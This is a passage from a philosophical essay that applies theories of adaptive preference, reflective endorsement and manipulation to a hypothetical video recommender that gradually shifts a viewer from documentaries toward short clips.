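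Nussbaum could agree, since she too judges preferences by their content. Khader has more to defend, because two of her three conditions are not about the outcome. Her best defence is that those two conditions help a designer choose a remedy. Changing the feed may restore the first viewer's sleep but will probably do little for the second, so a designer who accepts Dorsey's point about harm can still need to know a preference's history.

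### Disability

Judging a preference by its outcome can go badly wrong if we are mistaken about which outcomes are bad. Elizabeth Barnes made this objection to the capability approach in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). *What are Adaptive Preferences?* explains her argument. The capability approach treats a physical disability as the absence of a basic good such as bodily health, so it implies that a disabled life can't be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. A disabled person who prefers their own life then seems to prefer something worse, and the theorist dismisses the preference as a way of coping. Yet many disabled people say that they are flourishing.

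Nussbaum's defense of the list also risks being circular. She wants it to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but if valuing the items on the list is what makes a preference reliable, everyone who disagrees with the list is excluded in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* guards against a similar error by requiring that a definition of disability not stipulate that disability is harmful, because that would assume an answer to the question being investigated. But *Disability, rationality, and justice* points out that taking every report of satisfaction at face value could hide real injustice.

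*What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what others owe them. One of the Bengal widows may have gone hungry so that her children could eat, and been right that this was best by her own standards. Her preference was not irrational, but it would be a terrible reason to give widowers priority in health care. A society can therefore set a preference aside when it allocates resources without insulting anyone by calling them irrational. People still have to agree on what belongs on the list.

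Recommenders raise the same issue when a company generalises from contented users. A viewer who never searches the catalogue may be right to let the feed choose. That is a reason not to push the search box on this viewer, but it doesn't justify removing search for everyone.

### The charge of paternalism

Setting aside people's stated preferences in order to benefit them looks paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. For example, a government should make sure that everyone can eat well but not stop anyone from fasting. She admits that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning that many people don't do.

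Robeyns, by contrast, worries that a woman may leave a real opportunity unused because she believes it isn't open to her, or isn't for people like her. Respecting that as her free choice leaves the adaptation in place.

Khader answers that a change isn't imposed on people who help decide its aims and means. This works if they want to flourish, and she concedes that those who don't are the difficult cases. Involving people this way also takes time. An aid worker can spend months with thirty women, but a platform with millions of users could at best deliberate with a panel of them. For large datasets, Robeyns suggests comparing groups whose aspirations might have adapted, such as social classes, but she warns that researchers who find a difference can't always correct the data.

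Changing a preference can do harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that writers use "preference" for beliefs, choices, desires and values, and that changing values does the most harm because people's sense of who they are depends on them. Telling a viewer that the catalogue still has documentaries corrects a belief. A company that tried to wean someone off the sermons they watch every night would risk causing them serious distress.

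### A floor for the viewer

The company can't apply this approach to its viewer until it states a minimum that no user should fall below. It might decide, for example, that viewers should be able to get seven hours of sleep before a working day, stop watching when they planned to, and find out what else is available and why the feed shows what it does.

Say the viewer gets up at 6:30 am. In week one they stop watching at 11:00 pm, which leaves up to seven and a half hours for sleep. By week twelve they stop at 1:00 am, which leaves at most five and a half. The preference that matters here is for another clip over going to bed, not for clips over documentaries.

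The company can now check the viewer's preference against Khader's conditions. Regularly losing two hours of sleep plausibly conflicts with basic flourishing. The preference formed under poor conditions if the next clip starts automatically and the viewer can dismiss their time limit with one tap. The company can test whether the viewer would revise the preference by offering an enforced time limit and asking after a month whether they want to keep it. The preference fits Khader's definition well if the viewer sleeps better and keeps the limit, but badly if they turn it off knowing how the late nights affect them.

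A rule based only on the clock would misjudge some people. A nurse whose shift ends at midnight may watch until three and sleep until eleven, and treating her as deprived would be the mistake that Khader warns about. The company doesn't log when people sleep, so it would have to ask them, and some will reasonably refuse to answer.

Sleep also shows why it matters whether the floor is about capabilities or behaviour. Almost any viewer who stayed up could have gone to bed, so in a thin sense the capability to sleep is intact. The floor therefore needs to include the ability to stop as a separate item. Evidence about that ability would include how often viewers override limits they set themselves and whether they say afterwards that they had wanted to stop.

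The approach gives no guidance on preferences that meet the minimal standard. If the viewer watches from eight to ten and sleeps well, the rise in clips from 40% to 85% of choices raises no concern under this approach, even if the system pushed clips to increase watch time. The company could raise the standard by arguing that documentaries serve "senses, imagination and thought". But it would then be ranking kinds of entertainment and would lose the wide agreement that made a minimal standard attractive.

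### Capabilities in AI design

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of when an AI system benefits someone. They build on Sen's notation. A person has resources x (including information), personal characteristics c and social conditions s. By choosing a way of using the resources, f, the person reaches a combination of beings and doings:

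b = f(x; s, c)

Q is the set of combinations the person could reach. A threshold vector θ gives the minimum acceptable level of each basic capability, and Q* is the set of combinations in Q that meet every threshold. An interaction is permissible only if it leaves at least one combination in Q*. This requirement is deliberately weak, because people may reasonably give up some options for a benefit as long as they stay above the thresholds.

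The other requirement protects people's own plans. A function v scores each combination on each of the person's considered goals, without adding the scores up. One combination beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For each combination that was unbeaten before the interaction, the person must still have one afterwards that is at least as good on every goal.

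London and Heidari distinguish these considered values from everyday preferences, which may just reflect a passing desire. A system that serves only everyday preferences brings a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit has to improve either basic capabilities or the person's ability to pursue their life plans, and a rise in watch time doesn't show that either has improved. They also argue that a platform may be exploiting users when it profits from engagement that harms their health, even if nobody has deceived or coerced them.

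London and Heidari set stricter conditions on paternalism than Khader does. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified only if four conditions all hold: the friend knows what the man would choose, the man is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off is a small burden compared with taking the wrong train. A feed that locked at midnight without asking would normally fail this test, because the company could show the viewer the time instead. London and Heidari are more favourable to software that people set up in advance to limit their own use of social media.

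Capability sensitive design, which London and Heidari attribute to Jacobs, gives designers procedures for finding out from affected people what a system should help them do. Newman and colleagues model assistance as a human and a robot pursuing a goal the human has set. London and Heidari object that helping with a trivial goal would count as assistance under this model, and that the model leaves out the user's rights and well-being.

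London and Heidari's model specifies exactly which comparisons to make, but its hardest inputs depend on judgement. Someone has to set the thresholds, rate people's access to each capability, find out their considered values and choose the period to assess. London and Heidari say they don't intend the model for automated compliance checks.

The model is also hard to apply to feeds. If the documentaries stay in the catalogue but sink to the bottom of the feed, the viewer's options may look unchanged. Because the model counts information as a resource, an assessor could argue that burying the documentaries reduced those options, but would have to decide how low they must rank to count as a reduction.

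Changing values cause a more serious problem. Suppose the viewer cares about learning and relaxation. An evening of documentaries scores 3 for learning and 1 for relaxation, while an evening of clips scores 1 for learning and 3 for relaxation, so neither beats the other. If the company drops documentaries and the viewer has no other source of them, nothing left scores 3 for learning, so the company has violated the requirement to protect life plans. Offering clips that score 5 for relaxation would not make up for the loss. But suppose that by week twelve the viewer has stopped caring about learning. Clips now beat documentaries because only relaxation counts, and the company may drop the documentaries.

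London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in it to later work. Unless the test specifies whether the viewer's week-one or week-twelve values count, a company could pass it by first changing what the viewer values. Using the week-one values would prevent that, but it would also hold viewers to goals they may have had good reason to drop.

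## Judging a preference by whether the person endorses it

To apply London and Heidari's test, someone must decide whether the viewer's week-one or week-twelve values count, and the viewer is the obvious person to ask. Several philosophers would let the person whose preference has changed judge the new one. On their approach, a taste for clips is a problem only if the viewer, after thinking it over, would rather not have it. The company then doesn't have to rank kinds of entertainment. The approach also gives an answer about viewers who watch from eight to ten and sleep well, a case that a minimal standard of flourishing doesn't settle.

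### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open another clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition if she wanted to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients, but did not want to act on it.

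Frankfurt holds that a person's will is their own when they want to act on the desire that moves them to act. His standard counterexample is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing he didn't act on his craving. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather paint.

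The viewer's record shows 85% clips regardless of how they feel about watching them. The preference for clips is fully theirs if they are glad to have discovered clips, but not if they open each one wishing they had picked a documentary. They may also never have thought about it. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and teaching notes from Pomona College explain that a wanton's will isn't free either, because it has no such volitions to conform to. Many viewers are probably in this position about most of what they watch. Brown notes that some preferences form only when someone asks about them, so asking these viewers may create the attitude that the company hoped to find.

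A person can also approve of a habit they can't control. Scanlon discusses Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to be addicted and so acts freely when he takes the drug. But he still lacks free will, because he only happens to want the desire he acts on, and would take the drug even if he didn't want to have that desire. A company that asks the viewer only whether they like their habit would miss this, so it should also find out whether they could stop if they changed their mind.

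Frankfurt's test does not depend on how a person came to have a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups it with accounts on which neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher-order attitudes matters to their autonomy. A viewer who wholeheartedly approves of preferring clips therefore passes the test whether they discovered clips themselves, lost access to the documentaries or had clips pushed on them.

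### Learning how the want arose

John Christman's account brings history back in. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman published in 1991. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it;
- their lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
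- the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Replying to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) conceded that hypothetical conditions like the first are troublesome, because irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. He also noted that someone might love playing the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught them.

Christman's later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, deals with the piano player case by asking whether the person would disavow the resulting trait on learning how it came about. His example is a woman who has suppressed the memory of being tortured by kidnappers and is devoted to revolutionary activities only because of that torture. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. But someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict may still accept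 the character it gave them.

For Christman, disavowing a trait means being alienated from it, feeling it as an outside constraint and wanting to be rid of it, which is more than mild regret. Someone who accepts their inner conflicts with irony still meets his standard, so it is lower than Frankfurt's wholehearted endorsement. He adds that autonomous people must be able to change the traits they disavow, which the unwilling addict can't do however clearly he sees his situation.

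Suppose the company tells the viewer, "We moved clips up your feed because evenings that began with clips ran longer." The viewer may be annoyed with the company and still be fond of the street cooks. Their preference then passes Christman's later test, though it might fail the 1991 version, since they could well have resisted the push if they had noticed it. Another viewer with the same history may feel sick of clips after hearing the explanation, and that viewer's preference fails. The verdicts differ because the test applies to the preference, and the company's conduct has to be assessed separately.

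This test requires more of the company than Frankfurt's does. The company has to find out how the viewer's taste arose before it can tell them, and it may not be able to do that from its logs alone.

### Bruckner's defence of adapted wants

Donald Bruckner goes further, arguing that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He uses the person's own appraisal to distinguish these from the rest. Preferences routinely respond to past choices and available options, and people don't usually distrust their taste for the food they grew up with. Bruckner presumes that an adapted preference, like an ordinary one, gives a person some reason to act on it, though other reasons can outweigh it. He sets aside cases like the fox's, in which the preference changes because of a false belief about the unavailable option.

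Bruckner's view fits the history in which the company let its documentary licences lapse. The viewer has come to like clips and, on reflection, considers them a good way to spend an evening. On this view, the viewer has reason to keep watching clips, and the company needn't restore the documentaries to establish that.

A critic could reply that people who aim very low to avoid frustration waste their lives, however content they are. Bruckner disputes this. Even if he is right, a rational preference can be a poor guide to what others owe the person, as with the Bengal widows.

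Bruckner admits that he hasn't settled what counts as adequate reflection. People can reflectively endorse inconsistent preferences, so not just any reflection will do, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Tapping an answer on a pop-up presumably isn't enough, while watching a different feed for a week before answering seems closer to what he needs.

### Why the higher-order want should decide

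Frankfurt's critics ask why a second-order desire should represent what the person wants, when it is only another desire. If the viewer's wish for clips needs endorsement before it counts as theirs, their wish to prefer documentaries seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment stops the regress. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's objection that stopping it this way is arbitrary, and reports that Frankfurt later called his own notion "terribly obscure".

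Frankfurt then turned to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This avoids the regress, because the person doesn't need a further desire to be satisfied. But it is a worrying standard for feeds, because a viewer would meet it even if the system had lulled them into no longer caring how they spent their evenings.

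Watson's own solution was to rely on people's judgements about what is worth doing, which have a better claim to authority than a mere wish. But such judgements can also misrepresent the person. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, his religious upbringing leads him to describe his feelings as friendly concern, but his jealousy and cold sweats show that he loves her. The viewer's belief that they ought to prefer documentaries could likewise be left over from a parent who disapproved of television, while their delight in the instrument makers is their own.

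A questionnaire could hide this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that identifying with a desire can mean approving of it or merely acknowledging that one has it. If the company asks, "Do these videos reflect who you are?", a viewer who is ashamed of the habit may honestly answer yes.

Christman argues that people can have the authority to speak for themselves without being experts on themselves. He accepts the psychological evidence that people misread their own motives, but argues that what matters in democratic deliberation is that citizens adopt their values for themselves. This is a good reason for a company not to overrule a viewer who says what they want. It is a weaker reason for the company to rely on that answer to predict what would satisfy the viewer, because then the answer has to be accurate. Christman similarly notes that if a political theory holds that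 the state exists to serve interests people already have, it does depend on citizens knowing their own interests.

### When the feed has shaped the reflection

The other main objection is that an influence can change a person's standards along with their wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that oppression or manipulation may taint reflective judgements just as much as everyday decisions. Suppose many of the clips were jokes about people who sit through three-hour films. By week twelve the viewer prefers clips and also thinks a taste for documentaries is pretentious. They endorse their preference without hesitation, so it passes Frankfurt's test.

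Christman would not count reflection that takes place under factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, torture, or schooling that leaves people little chance to raise questions. Twelve weeks of jokes are much milder than any of these. If the condition excluded every influence on a person's standards, nobody's reflection would count, because everyone's standards have been influenced by something. But a condition that excludes only the extreme cases will miss most of the ways a feed influences people's standards.

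It is more practical to check whether the viewer can still take the other side seriously. The encyclopedia describes accounts on which self-government requires being able to evaluate one's motives and adjust them in response. On these accounts, someone whose education removed the ability to question their own attitudes would be governed by their "programmers". The company could ask the viewer what they used to like about documentaries, or ask its questions after a fortnight away from the feed. If the viewer still approves after both steps, that is better evidence than approval collected between two clips, though neither step removes all outside influence, since a fortnight away is also an influence.

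### Before, during and after

A person can reflect soundly and still reach different answers at different times. Suppose the viewer told the company in week one that they would hate to end up watching mostly clips, felt uneasy in week six but carried on, and is delighted in week twelve. If only the latest answer counts, a company can earn approval by changing the viewer thoroughly enough, but counting only the earliest would mean that no later change of mind could ever count.

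Some accounts in the encyclopedia's entry take the past into account by connecting autonomy to long-term plans. If a viewer resolved in January to learn some history and never reconsidered, the clips they watch in March conflict with a plan they still have. These accounts don't help if the viewer has dropped the plan. Three philosophers have worked on that harder case, mainly with people's own life choices in mind.

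L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices that give people an experience they couldn't have imagined and also change what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. In her thought experiment, someone can choose to become a vampire, and friends who have done so all recommend it. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether the person should do it, because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul suggests basing such a choice on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, including who one would become.

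Under her approach, the company would ask the viewer in week one whether they are curious to find out how their tastes might change. But the viewer has already seen clips and has a fair idea what more of them would be like, so the case isn't transformative in her full sense. The change also happens in small steps, so the viewer never faces a decision unless the designer creates one. Reports from earlier users have the same weakness as the vampires' advice. Brown cites Richard Pettigrew's more favourable view of such reports, that someone deciding whether to have a child can rationally consult the experience of similar parents. A company could tell new viewers about the experience of similar users, as long as it also asked users who had left.

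Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to acquire values they don't yet fully grasp. A student might take a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet see what makes it worth loving, and if she succeeds, her later self will understand her reasons better than she does now. Because the student was trying to become that later self, Callard can give the later self authority without saying that any change is good so long as the person ends up pleased with it.

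The viewer wasn't trying to become a lover of clips, so on Callard's account their week-twelve approval doesn't have the same standing. If they had joined the feed hoping to develop a taste for long documentaries, her account would count against the push toward clips, because it interfered with that effort. Her distinction is hard to apply from records, though, and people who drifted into a taste may sincerely remember the drift as growth.

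Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would have a chooser combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose a balanced feed would leave the viewer's tastes alone, and the viewer would value their evenings at 8 in both week one and week twelve. If the company pushes clips, the week-one self values the resulting evenings at 4 and the week-twelve self values them at 9. With a weight of w on the week-one self and 1 − w on the week-twelve self:

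balanced feed = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

push = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

The calculation favors the push if the week-one self gets less than a fifth of the weight. This makes the conflict explicit, but someone still has to choose the weight, and designers of formal objectives for AI systems that change preferences face the same choice. The calculation also assumes that a 9 in week twelve means as much as a 9 would have meant in week one. If the company chooses the weights, it can justify the push by making the later self enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew's method is easier to defend when people set the weights for their own selves.

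### Meta-preferences in AI research

AI researchers took up these ideas under the name of meta-preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) sort preferences by whether the person likes having them. Enjoying a film is a guilty pleasure if the person wishes they didn't, and a "righteous" one if they are glad they do. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish.

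Ashton and Franklin separate whether someone endorses a preference from whether they want it to change. Someone can have a guilty pleasure and be content to keep it. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that learned only from his choices would stop showing him mushroom recipes, which would help to preserve his dislike. A playlist that learned the same way could hold back Callard's music student.

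Ashton and Franklin mainly criticise technical proposals that try to remove a system's incentive to shift preferences, or to penalise shifts away from some "natural" course. They object that users welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes, and that causal analysis can't tell the welcome ones from the rest. They seem right about what users would say. But judging shifts by whether users welcome them is also vulnerable, as they recognise, because a system could first change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their approval. They leave open how easy that would be.

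Preference-change preferences address part of this problem because they concern the cause of a change as well as its result. A viewer might be happy to come to prefer clips through browsing, but not through a ranking tuned to keep them watching longer. Franklin and colleagues use the idea to distinguish permissible preference change, such as learning and character planning, from preference manipulation, such as subliminal influence and induced addiction. They also say that people have strong reason to want changes that serve their interests, help with their goals and come about without manipulation. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criterion that an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The feed that pushes clips probably counts as manipulative by that standard, because moving clips up the ranking gives the viewer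 nothing to reflect on. But almost any ranking could count as manipulative for the same reason, including one the viewer would welcome.

Franklin and colleagues also warn against always giving priority to meta-preferences. A weak wish to be someone who watches documentaries shouldn't automatically override a strong love of clips. People also resolve conflicts among their preferences differently depending on circumstances and framing.

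Brown applies Frankfurt's distinction to the signals that feeds use. He may stop at a video for twelve seconds because he wants more like it, because it catches his eye even though he thinks it's a waste of time, or because his spouse has started talking to him. Brown also quotes a simplified ranking formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The formula subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news but has no term for whether users want to be people who share such things.

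Brown concludes that current recommenders can't track second-order preferences because they rely mainly on behaviour, but his own evidence suggests that the problem is with clicks and viewing time in particular. He cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set screen-time limits they couldn't easily override. Without any incentive, 78% of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting such a limit is also behaviour, and it reveals a good deal about what people want to want.

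Brown also argues that feeds can help people work out what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A feed that showed users only what they had already asked for might never have prompted this. Brown contrasts House with Farah, an invented progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content. Farah infers that she must be behaving like a conservative and reduces contact with her relatives, although the system was mostly responding to her neighbourhood. Unexplained recommendations can therefore distort the self-knowledge that endorsement depends on.

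### What to ask the viewer, and when

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent before a recommendation changes their preferences, much as film classifications warn audiences. They also propose that the system show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether it is right. The viewer's case suggests asking such questions at several points over time.

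| When | What the company asks | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Week one, before the feed adapts | "Would you mind if this feed left you preferring shorter videos?" | The viewer has to judge a taste they don't yet have |
| Week six | "You're choosing more clips. Do you want that to continue?" | The question may provoke guilt, or create an opinion on the spot |
| Week twelve | "We showed you more clips because your evenings ran longer. Do you want to keep this feed?" | The feed may have changed the viewer's standards, or the explanation may be wrong |
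| Week eighteen, after six weeks of a balanced feed | "Which of the two feeds do you want from now on?" | The balanced feed has had its own influence |

The company has to store the early answers, because by week twelve the viewer may not remember objecting. It also has to allow for the tendency, cited by Christman, to credit oneself with good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones. A viewer who likes their new taste may insist that they found it unaided, and one who dislikes it may blame the feed for everything.

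Asking too often also has drawbacks. In another of Christman's examples, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the conversation may shake the relationship. Asking viewers every week whether they still want to learn Welsh could weaken their resolve in the same way. Platforms could instead ask a random sample of users a few well-timed questions and follow up with those who don't reply. This would do less damage than constant pop-ups and produce better evidence than answers from volunteers.

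If the viewer objected in week one and is delighted in week eighteen, the company can reasonably keep offering clips, since the viewer now wants them and has tried the alternative. But it shouldn't count the change as a benefit the viewer asked for, and the viewer's delight doesn't justify pushing clips on a new user who says they would hate to end up that way.

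## Telling manipulation from persuasion

Even if the viewer is delighted with clips and has tried the alternative, the company may have treated them badly in getting them to like clips. The teacher lied to her student, even though the lie led the student to a course she came to love. To judge the influence itself, a designer needs to know what separates manipulation from persuasion. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, but each fits only some of the familiar cases.

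### Bypassing reason

On the simplest definition, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses reason, meaning that it changes what people do without any input from their own deliberation. Subliminal advertising, as in Colburn's cinema, would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. Few real influences bypass reason completely. None of Irving's tactics with Tonya would count as manipulation on this definition, because she still makes up her own mind when he uses guilt, nagging and exaggeration.

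*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a manipulator who depends on his audience's reasoning. A politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. The tactic works only because the voters infer that he is like them and vote for him for that reason.

A looser version counts as manipulation any influence that works by something other than reasons. This covers too much, since it would include asking a bully to imagine being bullied, which appeals to feeling as much as to fact. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, also points out that people ask each other on dates flirtatiously without manipulating anyone. Widening "reason" to include fitting emotions would require saying which emotional appeals are fitting, which the definition was supposed to settle.

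### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. In one of their examples, a man who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober and thinks it was his own idea. The articles may be accurate, but his friends have steered him without his knowledge. If they had paraded martinis in front of him, he would have known what they were doing and could have taken it into account.

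The definition suits feeds, because users rarely know how a company has arranged what they see. Sunstein's *Manipulation* opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. The company wanted to know whether this would change the emotions users displayed, and it did.

Sunstein has also questioned whether "hidden" is clear enough to use in a definition. Governments put graphic warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need the details as long as their ordinary assumptions are reliable. A smoker who sees the picture can guess who put it there and roughly how it is meant to work. Viewers of a feed can guess that the company wants them to keep watching, but they may also assume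 that the feed offers clips because they like clips. In the push, that assumption is at best half true, since the system promoted clips to raise watch time. On this definition, the company could make the influence less manipulative just by explaining it where viewers would notice.

Guilt trips are the hardest cases for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, even though she may see what he is doing. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes the same point with the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, in which a small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb explodes, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. People often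 cite the advertisement as a classic example of manipulation, though its appeal to fear is entirely open.

Susser and colleagues reply that such cases aren't manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted and didn't, he persuaded her with a bad reason and the decision was still hers. This preserves the definition, but it puts a weekend of guilt in the same category as either a robbery or an argument, though it doesn't much resemble either.

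Other philosophers say that manipulators hide their intentions, not their influence. This fits Iago in *Othello*, who pretends to be a friend of the man he is ruining. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the whole family knows what the teenager wants.

### Interfering with reasons

Some recent definitions still treat manipulation as working against reason but don't require it to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulators intentionally use nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The victim keeps reasoning, and the manipulator exploits that reasoning.

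A case from Gorin shows the appeal of these definitions. Ms Jackson is ninety, very ill and determined to have every treatment available. Her doctor has already decided not to give her an expensive one. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. Both statements are true and equivalent. She finds the risk too great and "refuses" a treatment that he was never going to provide. Her reasoning still works, but he has used a known flaw in it to get her to decide against her own values.

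Gorin also gives the hardest counterexample. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. His advice was good, and you had good reasons to follow it. If you later read about the plan in his journal, you could still fairly conclude that he had been manipulating you.

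Gorin concludes that people can use good reasons manipulatively, because a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is sound. He defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons perfectly well. This would be a demanding standard for a media company. An editor might test three accurate headlines and keep the one with the most clicks, without asking whether it gives people a good reason to read the article. That may count as manipulation. It counts more clearly on Michael Klenk's related account, which focuses on carelessness about reasons rather than deliberate disregard for them.

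None of these definitions specifies which reasons matter. A viewer who loves videos of street cooks has a reason to open another clip at midnight, but a doctor would say they have a better reason to go to bed. Unless a definition specifies whether to judge reasons by the person's own aims, their health or something else, two assessors can apply it to the same feed and disagree.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should follow people's own judgement about what they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

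Someone can manipulate another person without saying anything false. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid that her employer will lay people off, and Jack mentions the layoffs because she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

It also explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one of Barnhill's cases and innocent in another. The guilt that Janice's father makes her feel about Brazil is excessive, and he knows it. If she had embezzled money and he made her feel guilty until she returned it, the guilt would be appropriate and he wouldn't be manipulating her. Sellers who bake cookies before an open house are manipulating the buyers, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in the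 window isn't manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies.

Noggle uses the influencer's own beliefs to determine what the ideal settings are. He models this on lying, since people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it happens to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify manipulation. On Noggle's account, an advertiser who sincerely believes the product's slogans manipulates nobody, though he may be doing something else wrong. The account also means that outsiders can seldom tell whether manipulation has occurred. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, they would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what he expected his words to do. Noggle therefore thinks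 manipulation is a poor candidate for punishment.

A regulator might therefore prefer to ask, as Hanna does, whether the belief or emotion is objectively faulty. An outsider can check whether an advertisement exaggerates a danger without knowing what anyone was thinking. But by this standard, people who pass on a false rumour they believe can count as manipulating others.

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's definition but narrows it. She excludes lying and intimidation, which she admits may look ad hoc, and influences that make people fall short of the ideals in ways that usually serve their own interests. In her example, an adviser tells a president that a war will get him re-elected. The adviser feeds the president's already excessive self-interest, but Barnhill sees this as persuasion. She still allows that manipulation can benefit its target. For example, a nurse manipulates a stubborn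 patient for his own good when she gets him to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he will make her beg.

Pressure is the main problem for trickery definitions. Suppose Irving tells Tonya, truthfully, that he will sulk for a week if she goes to the party. Noggle treats sulking as manipulative when it makes the sulker's wishes seem more important than they are. But Tonya may know that his wishes shouldn't count for much and stay home to avoid an unpleasant week. Her beliefs and feelings are not faulty, yet most people would still say he manipulated her.

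### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King put manipulation between persuasion and coercion in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he is intimidated and wants a good relationship with his doctor, so he agrees. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say such pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

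If manipulation is defined as a kind of pressure, nagging, sulking and peer pressure are standard cases. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so the definition can't cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the definition claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

The definition of manipulation as pressure may also cover too much. A man and a woman grab the same ten-dollar coat, and he glares and says she'll be sorry if she doesn't let go. She doesn't expect him to hurt her, but she lets go. Barnhill calls this intimidation rather than manipulation, because the man overpowers the woman's will instead of working on it. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest analyses of manipulation in 1978, counted pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness.

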